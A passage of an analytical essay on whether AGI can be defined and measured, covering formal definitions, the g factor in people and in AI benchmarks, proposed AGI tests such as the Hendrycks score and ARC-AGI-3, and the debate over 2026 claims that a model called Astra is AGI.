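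Hassabis is right that the two ideas are different, and LeCun's side is right that people aren't universal in practice. But neither standard is much use for defining AGI. A cheap laptop is also a universal computer, given enough time and memory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. And nothing is good at every possible problem, as Goertzel conceded. When we call a person or an AI general, we usually mean something in between. For example, the title "general practitioner" distinguishes a doctor from a heart surgeon, even though she can't treat every disease.

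Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that semantics matter when choosing a whole field's goal, and that the belief that human intelligence is general has encouraged researchers to copy people when they could aim for something better. This is a reason to want a different goal, but it doesn't show that the definitions they reject, such as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult, are inconsistent.

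Their proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This gives research a clearer direction than "generally smarter than humans", but it is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. It is also incomplete, because they leave "useful" undefined and say that others can decide whether it means economic value or something else.

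### AGI relative to what?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that the statement "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power and time the system may use. Once those are fixed, Majumdar requires an AGI to satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer from one task to another, and robustness.

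The central theorem is that whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks used to judge it. A system that does well at one task and badly at another can qualify if the mix contains only the first, but fails if it contains only the second. This is a good reason to ask anyone who announces AGI what mix of tasks they have in mind.

But Majumdar's proof doesn't support the further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from counting as AGI. The proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5% of tasks, and the system fails 1%. Then shifting up to 4% of the mix to tasks it always fails won't break the breadth condition. The proof that robustness can't be universal has a similar gap, because it works only if the definition allows no failures.

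Another theorem in the paper states that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is AGI by inspecting its code. Majumdar infers that AI can't improve itself by a method that depends on certifying its own generality. But an AI that improves AI could rely on test results instead, and Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve its measured performance this way. Similarly, no program can decide for every possible program whether it will ever print the word "hello", but we can still find out what a particular program does by running it.

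Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" when they don't specify the tasks. A car has no single figure for miles per gallon, since it uses more fuel in traffic than on an open road, but regulators can still measure fuel economy by fixing a standard mix of driving. Similarly, a forecaster who says which jobs an AI will do, how well and at what cost mostly meets Majumdar's demand.

### Which complaints a formula can answer

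A formula is more useful against the charge that AGI is incoherent than against the other three complaints about it. Once we choose a reference machine, every agent has a Legg–Hutter score, even though nobody can calculate it. It is therefore not contradictory to say that one agent is more generally intelligent than another.

A formula reduces vagueness by replacing "a wide range" with a number, but somebody still has to decide how high the number must be for AGI. A formula that requires the shortest possible program also doesn't provide a test.

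Formulas make the rival meanings of AGI easier to see, but they don't remove them. Legg and Hutter's definition would give the giant table of stored answers a high score, because it performs well in so many environments. Chollet's would give it a score near zero, because it started with the answers and learned nothing. Both definitions are exact, and we can't decide which to prefer with more mathematics.

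Each formula also leaves us to choose a reference machine, a set of tasks or a mix of them. To do so, we have to decide which tasks matter, and most people who define AGI choose the tasks that humans do, as Legg himself did in his 2025 definition.

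## Is there a single general ability, in people or in machines?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers have since found the same pattern across many countries and many sets of tests. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying ability, general intelligence, or g. Becker doubts that g exists and takes this as a reason to doubt that AGI means much.

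### How psychologists get from test scores to g

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In Spearman's theory, a student's grade in a subject such as English or math depends on general ability (g), an ability specific to that subject, and luck. The specific abilities are unrelated to one another, so only g makes grades in different subjects correlate.

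This theory predicts that among students with the same g, those who are better at English should be no better at math. Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) reports that Spearman's own data roughly fit this prediction, but larger and more varied data didn't. Psychologists then turned to more complicated theories. A common one has g at the top, broad abilities such as abstract reasoning and stored knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

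Researchers extract g by factor analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, or spread, in people's results. In the simplest version, if k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first factor accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the typical share for people, while Shalizi puts it nearer a third.

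### Why Shalizi calls g a myth

Becker takes his objection from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who points out that if all the correlations are positive, a theorem about matrices guarantees a first factor to which every test contributes positively. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this factor will be big, but it often is. Shalizi generated random positive correlations for five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance. Test designers also strengthen g, because they tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones.

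It is natural to reply that the correlations must have some common cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that they needn't. For a tiny version of his argument, suppose that memory, vocabulary and speed are completely independent, so that knowing how good someone's memory is tells you nothing about their vocabulary. Each test score is the sum of two of these abilities:

| Test | Memory | Vocabulary | Speed |
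|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |

Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so they correlate at 0.5. By the formula above, the first factor accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3, or 67%, of the variance. Yet no ability contributes to all three tests, and the "g" in this example is just the total of three separate abilities.

Shalizi simulated a larger version with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Every test drew on at least 232 abilities, and only three abilities were common to all 11. A single factor still accounted for 48% of the variance among 1,000 simulated people, and the scores passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough to explain them. The 48% was higher than the average over a thousand repetitions, which was 29%.

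Shalizi doesn't believe the mind works like this. Real IQ tests fail the check that his imaginary ones passed. He accepts that a general ability might exist, but argues that the correlations are no evidence for it, just as a clock stopped at twelve is no evidence that it's noon.

### Does it matter what causes g?

Defenders of g reply that it is useful whatever its cause. Krakauer cites research in which g strongly predicts education, job performance and health, and in which g scores from independently assembled sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

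Shalizi grants that IQ predicts some things, though less than its admirers say, but he argues that this doesn't show it measures a single trait. A score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, he says, and it would clearly measure several traits. The agreement between different sets of tests is stronger evidence for a single ability, though Thomson's model could also produce it if each set drew on enough of the same abilities.

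Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out separate but help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a bigger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. Over the years, these effects make abilities correlate across the population, so in the model g is a result of development rather than a general ability that drives it.

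So g can exist as a statistical summary without being a thing in the head. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement but doesn't explain how a car moves. Shalizi's argument removes one popular reason for believing in an underlying cause, but it doesn't undermine the summary.

### The g factor in AI models

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI, with models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Kearns (2026) used thousands of open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Epoch AI focused on newer benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed ten widely used benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks. An earlier study by David Ilić and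 Gilles Gignac provides a comparison.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 or later, among the 39 in its index | about half |
| Kearns, 2026 | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
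| *AGC-Bench*, 2026 | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

In August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* put the figure at 79.4% for leading models. Models that rank high in one subject also tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between models' rankings on benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding, and 0.79 between their rankings on benchmarks from the same category.

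In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, and identified them as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats conflicts between such analyses as a sign that researchers haven't used a wide enough range of tests.

### What else could the common factor be?

These percentages are mostly higher than the human ones, but that doesn't mean AI models have more general intelligence than people. If you gave the same tests to five-year-olds and adults, the adults would score higher on nearly all of them, and the first factor would mostly reflect age. Something similar happens when researchers compare old AI models with new ones. After Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

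Size may matter too, because bigger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve along which they tend to rise, and added information about size, two factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But the same adjustment without the information about size gave almost the same result, so size doesn't seem to have caused the split. In a simpler and more informative check, Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves a good deal unexplained.

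Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and the tests can be alike. All 19 of Kearns's tasks, for example, are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark. And developers know which benchmarks customers look at, so they can train for all of them.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once. This is Thomson's problem again, because we can't tell from the correlations alone which world we live in.

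Epoch's second factor is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it tend to be good at using a computer to carry out tasks, but bad at vision and advanced math. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at math.

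Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as developers specialize. Its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months. But each group had only seven models, and *One Capability or Many?* reports a share of 79.4% for leading models, which doesn't suggest a collapse since.

### The case against general intelligence

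Some psychologists reject the idea of a single general ability. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly and flexibly but make them poor at long-term planning. She expects machines to have similar limits.

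Gopnik may be right that some abilities conflict, but Krakauer's results don't show it. In the models' original scores, all ten correlations between tests were positive. After he subtracted the common factor, seven were negative, which he reads as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But much of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. If you subtract a student's average from each of her five grades, the remainders must add up to zero, so some have to be negative if others are positive. For five equally weighted tests, we should expect an average correlation of about −0.25 between the remainders, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24.

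In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a 2022 exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker accepted g as a statistic but called "general intelligence" meaningless as a goal for AI. He complained that most descriptions of AGI are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, he argued, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and we should expect "better and better gadgets", not AGI.

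Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition either, but gave the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said and thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker answered that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including world politics, and that speed is little help in searching a vast space of theories. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding the right theories as well as the extra speed.

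Aaronson's example depends on a computer being able to simulate Einstein's brain. If that is possible, he has described, without defining intelligence, something that most people would call superintelligent. Pinker is right that this Einstein might be foolish about politics, but that only means brilliance in one field is a poor test of generality.

Pinker's own definition also undermines his conclusion. It is very close to Legg and Hutter's, and they went on to add up an agent's results across many environments. A single player can be good at two games even if a strategy that is clever in one is stupid in the other. One model can now write software, draft contracts and do mathematics, so AI has not developed only as a collection of separate gadgets.

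Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is more cautious. He told Scientific American that IQ tests reflect what a culture values and teaches at a given time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which almost nobody could do a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors, who knew more about growing food. Similarly, if developers mostly test AI models on coding and math, the first factor will mostly reflect those skills.

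### Why jagged profiles trouble any single score

What is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa, an observation called Moravec's paradox. People who score high on difficult tests can usually manage easy tasks too, but an AI with high scores may not. For example, a model that has read millions of legal documents may have had very little practice at following what happens in a picture.

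Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models, mostly from 2025, with small groups of people on psychological tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. In puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern, people averaged 81% with pictures but only about 44% with letters and symbols. The models tended to do better with text. In a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the images, although the text contained no new information. Only two of the ten models had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did.

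The same researchers found a first factor that explained 75% of the variance across benchmarks. There is no contradiction, because factor analysis only picks up differences between models and so misses any weakness they all share. If every model scored zero at folding laundry, for example, laundry would have no effect on the first factor, however much variance that factor explained.

An average can hide a weakness too. Suppose a bookkeeper has to read invoices, apply tax rules and learn from last month's mistakes. One system scores 80 on each task. Another scores 100, 100 and 40. Both average 80, but the second may keep making the same mistakes. Current AI models may have a similar weakness. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best model scored 56% on a benchmark of rebuilding real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Yet when models played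 a complex board game repeatedly, Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from experience.

### Does AGI need g?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker moves from the weak statistical case for g to the lack of "a concrete notion of general intelligence", and concludes that defining AGI "looks shaky too". This doesn't follow. Even if Thomson's model is right and people have thousands of separate abilities and no g, a machine with the same abilities could still do what people do, and so meet most definitions of AGI. Similarly, a general hospital can treat nearly every disease because it has many kinds of specialists.

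Krakauer would disagree, because he thinks one factor should explain more and more of the variance as AI progresses toward AGI. But between the two periods he compared, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% while the factor's share of the variance fell. By his standard, AI became less general as it got better at the tests. It is more natural to say that the share of variance measures something other than how much a system can do.

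Becker's doubts weaken claims about *amounts* of intelligence more, and AI benchmarks don't provide the missing unit of measurement. Epoch's index now combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, which Lewis (2026) compares to IQ in *General capability*. But the modeling assumptions determine the size of each step on that scale, so equal gains on the index don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability.

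Whether there is a single general ability also affects what we can infer from a test. In Epoch's deep world, a model that did well on a broad set of tests would probably do well at jobs it hadn't been tested on. In the contingent world, it might fail at tasks its developers hadn't trained it for, and they would have to pay to train each new ability separately. AGI could exist in either world, but recognizing it in the contingent one would take a much longer test.

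## What tests are there for AGI, and has any system passed them?

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. He suggested that we call a machine intelligent if a judge, exchanging text messages with the machine and with a person, can't reliably tell which is which. Kahn points out that weak programs have done well on this test. In the 1960s the chatbot Eliza fooled some people, often by answering them with questions. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live version of the test, although it lacked most human abilities.

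Scientific American mentions another informal proposal, the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. But an engineer might build a robot that could do only that. Newer tests sample many abilities and compare the results with people's. They differ in which abilities they include, which people they use for comparison, and how well a machine must perform.

### Levels instead of a yes or no

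In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the main thresholds for systems that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent AGI" does as well as the median skilled person, an "expert AGI" does as well as someone at the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. Morris's team rated the leading models of 2023 as only "emerging AGI", according to *AGI Defined*, and Todd reports that the 2025 update of the team's paper kept that rating.

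The comparison is with *skilled* people, which matters because the median professional translator is much harder to beat than a random adult. But the framework didn't come with a fixed list of tasks, so two people could still assign the same system to different levels.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether an AI matches a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical theory of human intelligence that has shaped most modern IQ tests.

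| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Math | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into parts. In reasoning, for example, a system can earn 4 points for discovering a rule from examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. One memory test is to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and one speed test is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Physical skills such as cooking don't count.

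The pass mark is 100%. GPT-5 fell far short, partly because it stored nothing from past conversations and still stated falsehoods as facts. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so graders may disagree. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no model newer than GPT-5.

### How weights and pass marks change the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. An office that cares mostly about knowledge, reading and writing, math, and reasoning might give those four abilities 20 points each and divide the other 20 points equally among the remaining six. That would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 79%. If the four got 5 points each and the other six shared 80 equally, its score would be 46%.

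Neither change affects whether GPT-5 is AGI by the Hendrycks standard, because a score of 100% requires full marks for every ability, whatever the weights. The weights only affect how close a system seems to be. If the pass mark were lower, the verdict would depend on the weights and on whether a system is judged by its average or its weakest ability.

We can compare GPT-5 with two imaginary systems. System A scores 100% on everything except storing long-term memories, where it scores zero. System B scores 80% on everything.

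| | Average | Weakest ability | Average of at least 85%? | At least 75% for every ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | fails | fails |
| System A | 90% | 0% | passes | fails |
| System B | 80% | 80% | fails | passes |

The two rules lead to opposite verdicts on A and B. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves use System A as an example and say it would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. An average makes sense if strengths can make up for weaknesses, as they can in a quiz team. It makes less sense for a pilot, whose excellent navigation can't make up for being unable to land.

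### Objections to the Hendrycks score

A perfect score isn't necessary for general intelligence. A deaf person would lose points for hearing and a blind person for vision, but both are generally intelligent. Many people with college degrees would also fall short, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list.

A score of 100% may not be sufficient either. Todd suspects that a system could achieve it and still lack abilities that are hard to turn into a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their list isn't exhaustive, that their knowledge tests are selective, and that their examples are specific to English.

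Deciding how a test should treat tools is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish real abilities from "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread an enormous transcript, and one with unreliable knowledge can search the web. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a job takes weeks. That is a good reason to test such systems on long jobs, but a weaker reason to ignore the workaround when it succeeds, since people also keep diaries and look things up. GPT-5 sometimes reasons in writing before it answers, and the score doesn't treat that as a contortion.

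A Google DeepMind team that includes Shane Legg takes the opposite approach to tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the whole system. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, because a system that looks up historical dates isn't showing that it remembers them. At a minimum, the team requires that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

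They also complain that earlier tests, including the Hendrycks score, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Comparing AI with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

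For each faculty, a large group of people would take the same tests as the AI under the same conditions. The group would be representative of adults who have at least finished high school. The AI's result would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. The test questions would be private, so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would audit the results.

Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark for AGI, although Kahn reports that their proposal requires a system to reach at least the human median in all ten faculties. They say a system above the median in every faculty would probably do well in many real situations, and that even one at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny.

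A typical person would not reach the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 people in the sample would be above the median in every one. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the figure is one in 11. Requiring this of an AI might still be sensible, since an employer may want a system with no serious weaknesses.

Nobody can apply the full test yet. Burnell and colleagues scored only imaginary systems, and they say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a contest to build the missing tests, with $200,000 in prize money according to Kahn.

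### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in Chollet's series, tests how efficiently a system learns. Players get simple turn-based games with no instructions, so they have to work out by experiment what their moves do, what counts as winning and how to win. The benchmark counts moves as well as successes, because a player who needs fewer moves has learned from less experience.

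The organizers tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. This leaves out players who got stuck, so the baseline is probably a little better than a typical person would manage.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and its best score was 62.7%. In a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and its best score was 99.9%. With this second harness, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

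If we test whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, 99.9% is the relevant score. People keep their train of thought between moves, and they would probably play worse too if they could keep only written notes. But the standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

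Astra's score of 99.9% doesn't show that it is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that such a score wouldn't, and it repeated after Astra's result that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Still, the result is more impressive than a high score on a test of knowledge. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would still need more moves than people even after it could solve the games.

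### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose tasks that people would recognize as achievements. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

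1. Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it accurately without spoilers.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
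6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The same system must be used for all ten tasks, although developers may adapt it to each one with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide whether AI succeeds. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

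They count four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. To pass, a system must therefore do at least two of the last four. It is hard to think of a person who could do that and also write good legal briefs and 10,000 lines of flawless code. A system could therefore match a well-educated adult in every respect and still fail this test.

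Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, blurs this difference by describing the ten tasks as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition tangible. But the tasks are ten months older than the paper containing that definition, and they include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do.

The main tests therefore compare AI with quite different people:

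| Test | Compared with | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, 2023 | people with the relevant skill | the median, for "competent AGI" | only "emerging AGI" in the 2025 update |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a highly proficient, well-educated adult | 100% | GPT-5: 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | adults who finished high school | none set | no real system scored |
| ARC-AGI-3 | members of the public who completed the level | none for AGI | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% |
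| Marcus and Brundage | ordinary adults, experts and the very best | 8 of 10 tasks | judges decide after 2027 |

### Who says that AGI has arrived?

Several people announced in 2026 that AGI already existed. In January the writer Robin Sloan argued that "generality has been achieved", because earlier systems each had a particular purpose, while language models turned out to be useful for almost anything (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan uses "general" to mean the opposite of "narrow". The claim is hard to dispute in that sense, but it leaves open whether AI can do what people do.

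Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in Nature in February. They argued that a general intelligence needs enough breadth and depth of ability, but doesn't need to be perfect or good at everything, since no human is. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single silly mistake disqualifies a system. But it leaves open how much breadth is enough, and AI's weaknesses can matter more than a typical person's. An employer can teach geometry to someone who is bad at it, but will find it hard to employ someone who can't remember yesterday's instructions.

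Jensen Huang's claim in March rested on Lex Fridman's test of building a billion-dollar company, and Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. In the same conversation, Huang said there was zero chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he announced AGI again on September 6, this time crediting Astra. Roytburg notes that Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar test. An analyst told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but this would remain hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

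Information Age reported that Greg Brockman told reporters in 2026 that if we look back in a few years and ask when AGI was created, "it might be about this model", referring to Astra. He stressed that Astra could operate a computer, often faster than people. Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

The consulting firm Forrester did have a definition, which it had published 13 months earlier. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that Astra met the definition and had reached the first of four stages. Forrester deserves some credit for not changing its definition after seeing the results, though the definition may still set a low standard.

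### What critics made of Astra

Marcus called Astra a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he felt vindicated because the model kept explicit symbolic notes about how each ARC game worked, an approach he had recommended for years. But he didn't know how robust this ability was, and he suspected Astra would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's announcement, he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and AGI Society reports that Marcus also pointed to his own ten tasks.

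Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks paper, so he has endorsed two standards, one much harder than the other. The harder one came first, so it would be unfair to say he invented it to avoid conceding. But someone who believes that a well-educated adult is the right comparison can't treat a failure to write Oscar-caliber screenplays as evidence against Astra.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such a failure would show only that Astra doesn't match *all* human abilities. Astra could still meet the definitions that ask for "most".

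AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over several decades and concluded that none is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. For some of the older tests, including Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

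The comparison also depends on which system is being judged. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, and that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems can.

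Test scores can also depend on an unstated choice about how reliable a system must be. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that Astra can work on its own for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. None of the common definitions of AGI specifies a required success rate.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests looking for signs of AGI in interest rates. He told Roytburg that if investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, real interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of the rise to spending by the big cloud companies. Astra added little to the rise. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields tended to fall slightly around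 major model releases. Interest rates are useful evidence of what investors expect, but investors might expect slow growth either because AI can't do the work or because companies will be slow to use it.

No comparable set of results seems to be public for models released after Astra.

### Does the disagreement show that AGI is incoherent?

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that there is no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" by which to judge whether Astra is AGI. She argues that a high score shows that a system is good at a particular benchmark, but can't by itself show that the system belongs to a new category of intelligence.

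She is right about the single word "AGI", but a word with several rival meanings isn't necessarily incoherent. The requirements of the different tests are compatible, which we wouldn't expect if the concept were incoherent. A single system could in principle get full marks on the Hendrycks list, beat the median adult in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, solve the ARC games in either harness and complete eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, though it would have to be extraordinarily capable.

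Huxiu concludes instead that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, because a system that had crossed the threshold would end the dispute. This assumes that there is only one threshold. The dispute is good evidence that no system has met every standard, but we can't infer from it whether Astra has met a particular one.

The tests reflect several concepts of AGI, which differ in kind as well as strictness. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, the Hendrycks score measures a range of existing abilities, and the Marcus–Brundage tasks require finished work. A system might learn games quickly but still write dull screenplays. AGI existed before Astra by Sloan's standard, but someone would have to grade Astra to determine whether it meets the Hendrycks standard.

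## Is the brain a computer?

Becker says that the brain isn't a computer, and plenty of neuroscientists say that it is. Both could be right, because the word has several meanings. It originally referred to people. In the seventeenth century a computer was someone who did calculations, as the French neuroscientist Romain Brette points out in *Brains as Computers* (2022), and the machines later inherited the name. At least four meanings are in use today:

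| A computer is... | Examples |
|---|---|
| a device built like a laptop, with a processor that works through stored instructions and a separate memory | laptops, phones |
| anything programmable, so that new instructions make it do a new job | also quantum computers and some analog machines |
| anything that carries out an algorithm | also a person doing long division |
| anything that processes information | perhaps also a thermostat or a bacterium |

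An algorithm is a finite list of simple instructions. In 1936 Turing made this idea precise by describing an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Most computer scientists accept that such a machine could carry out any algorithm.

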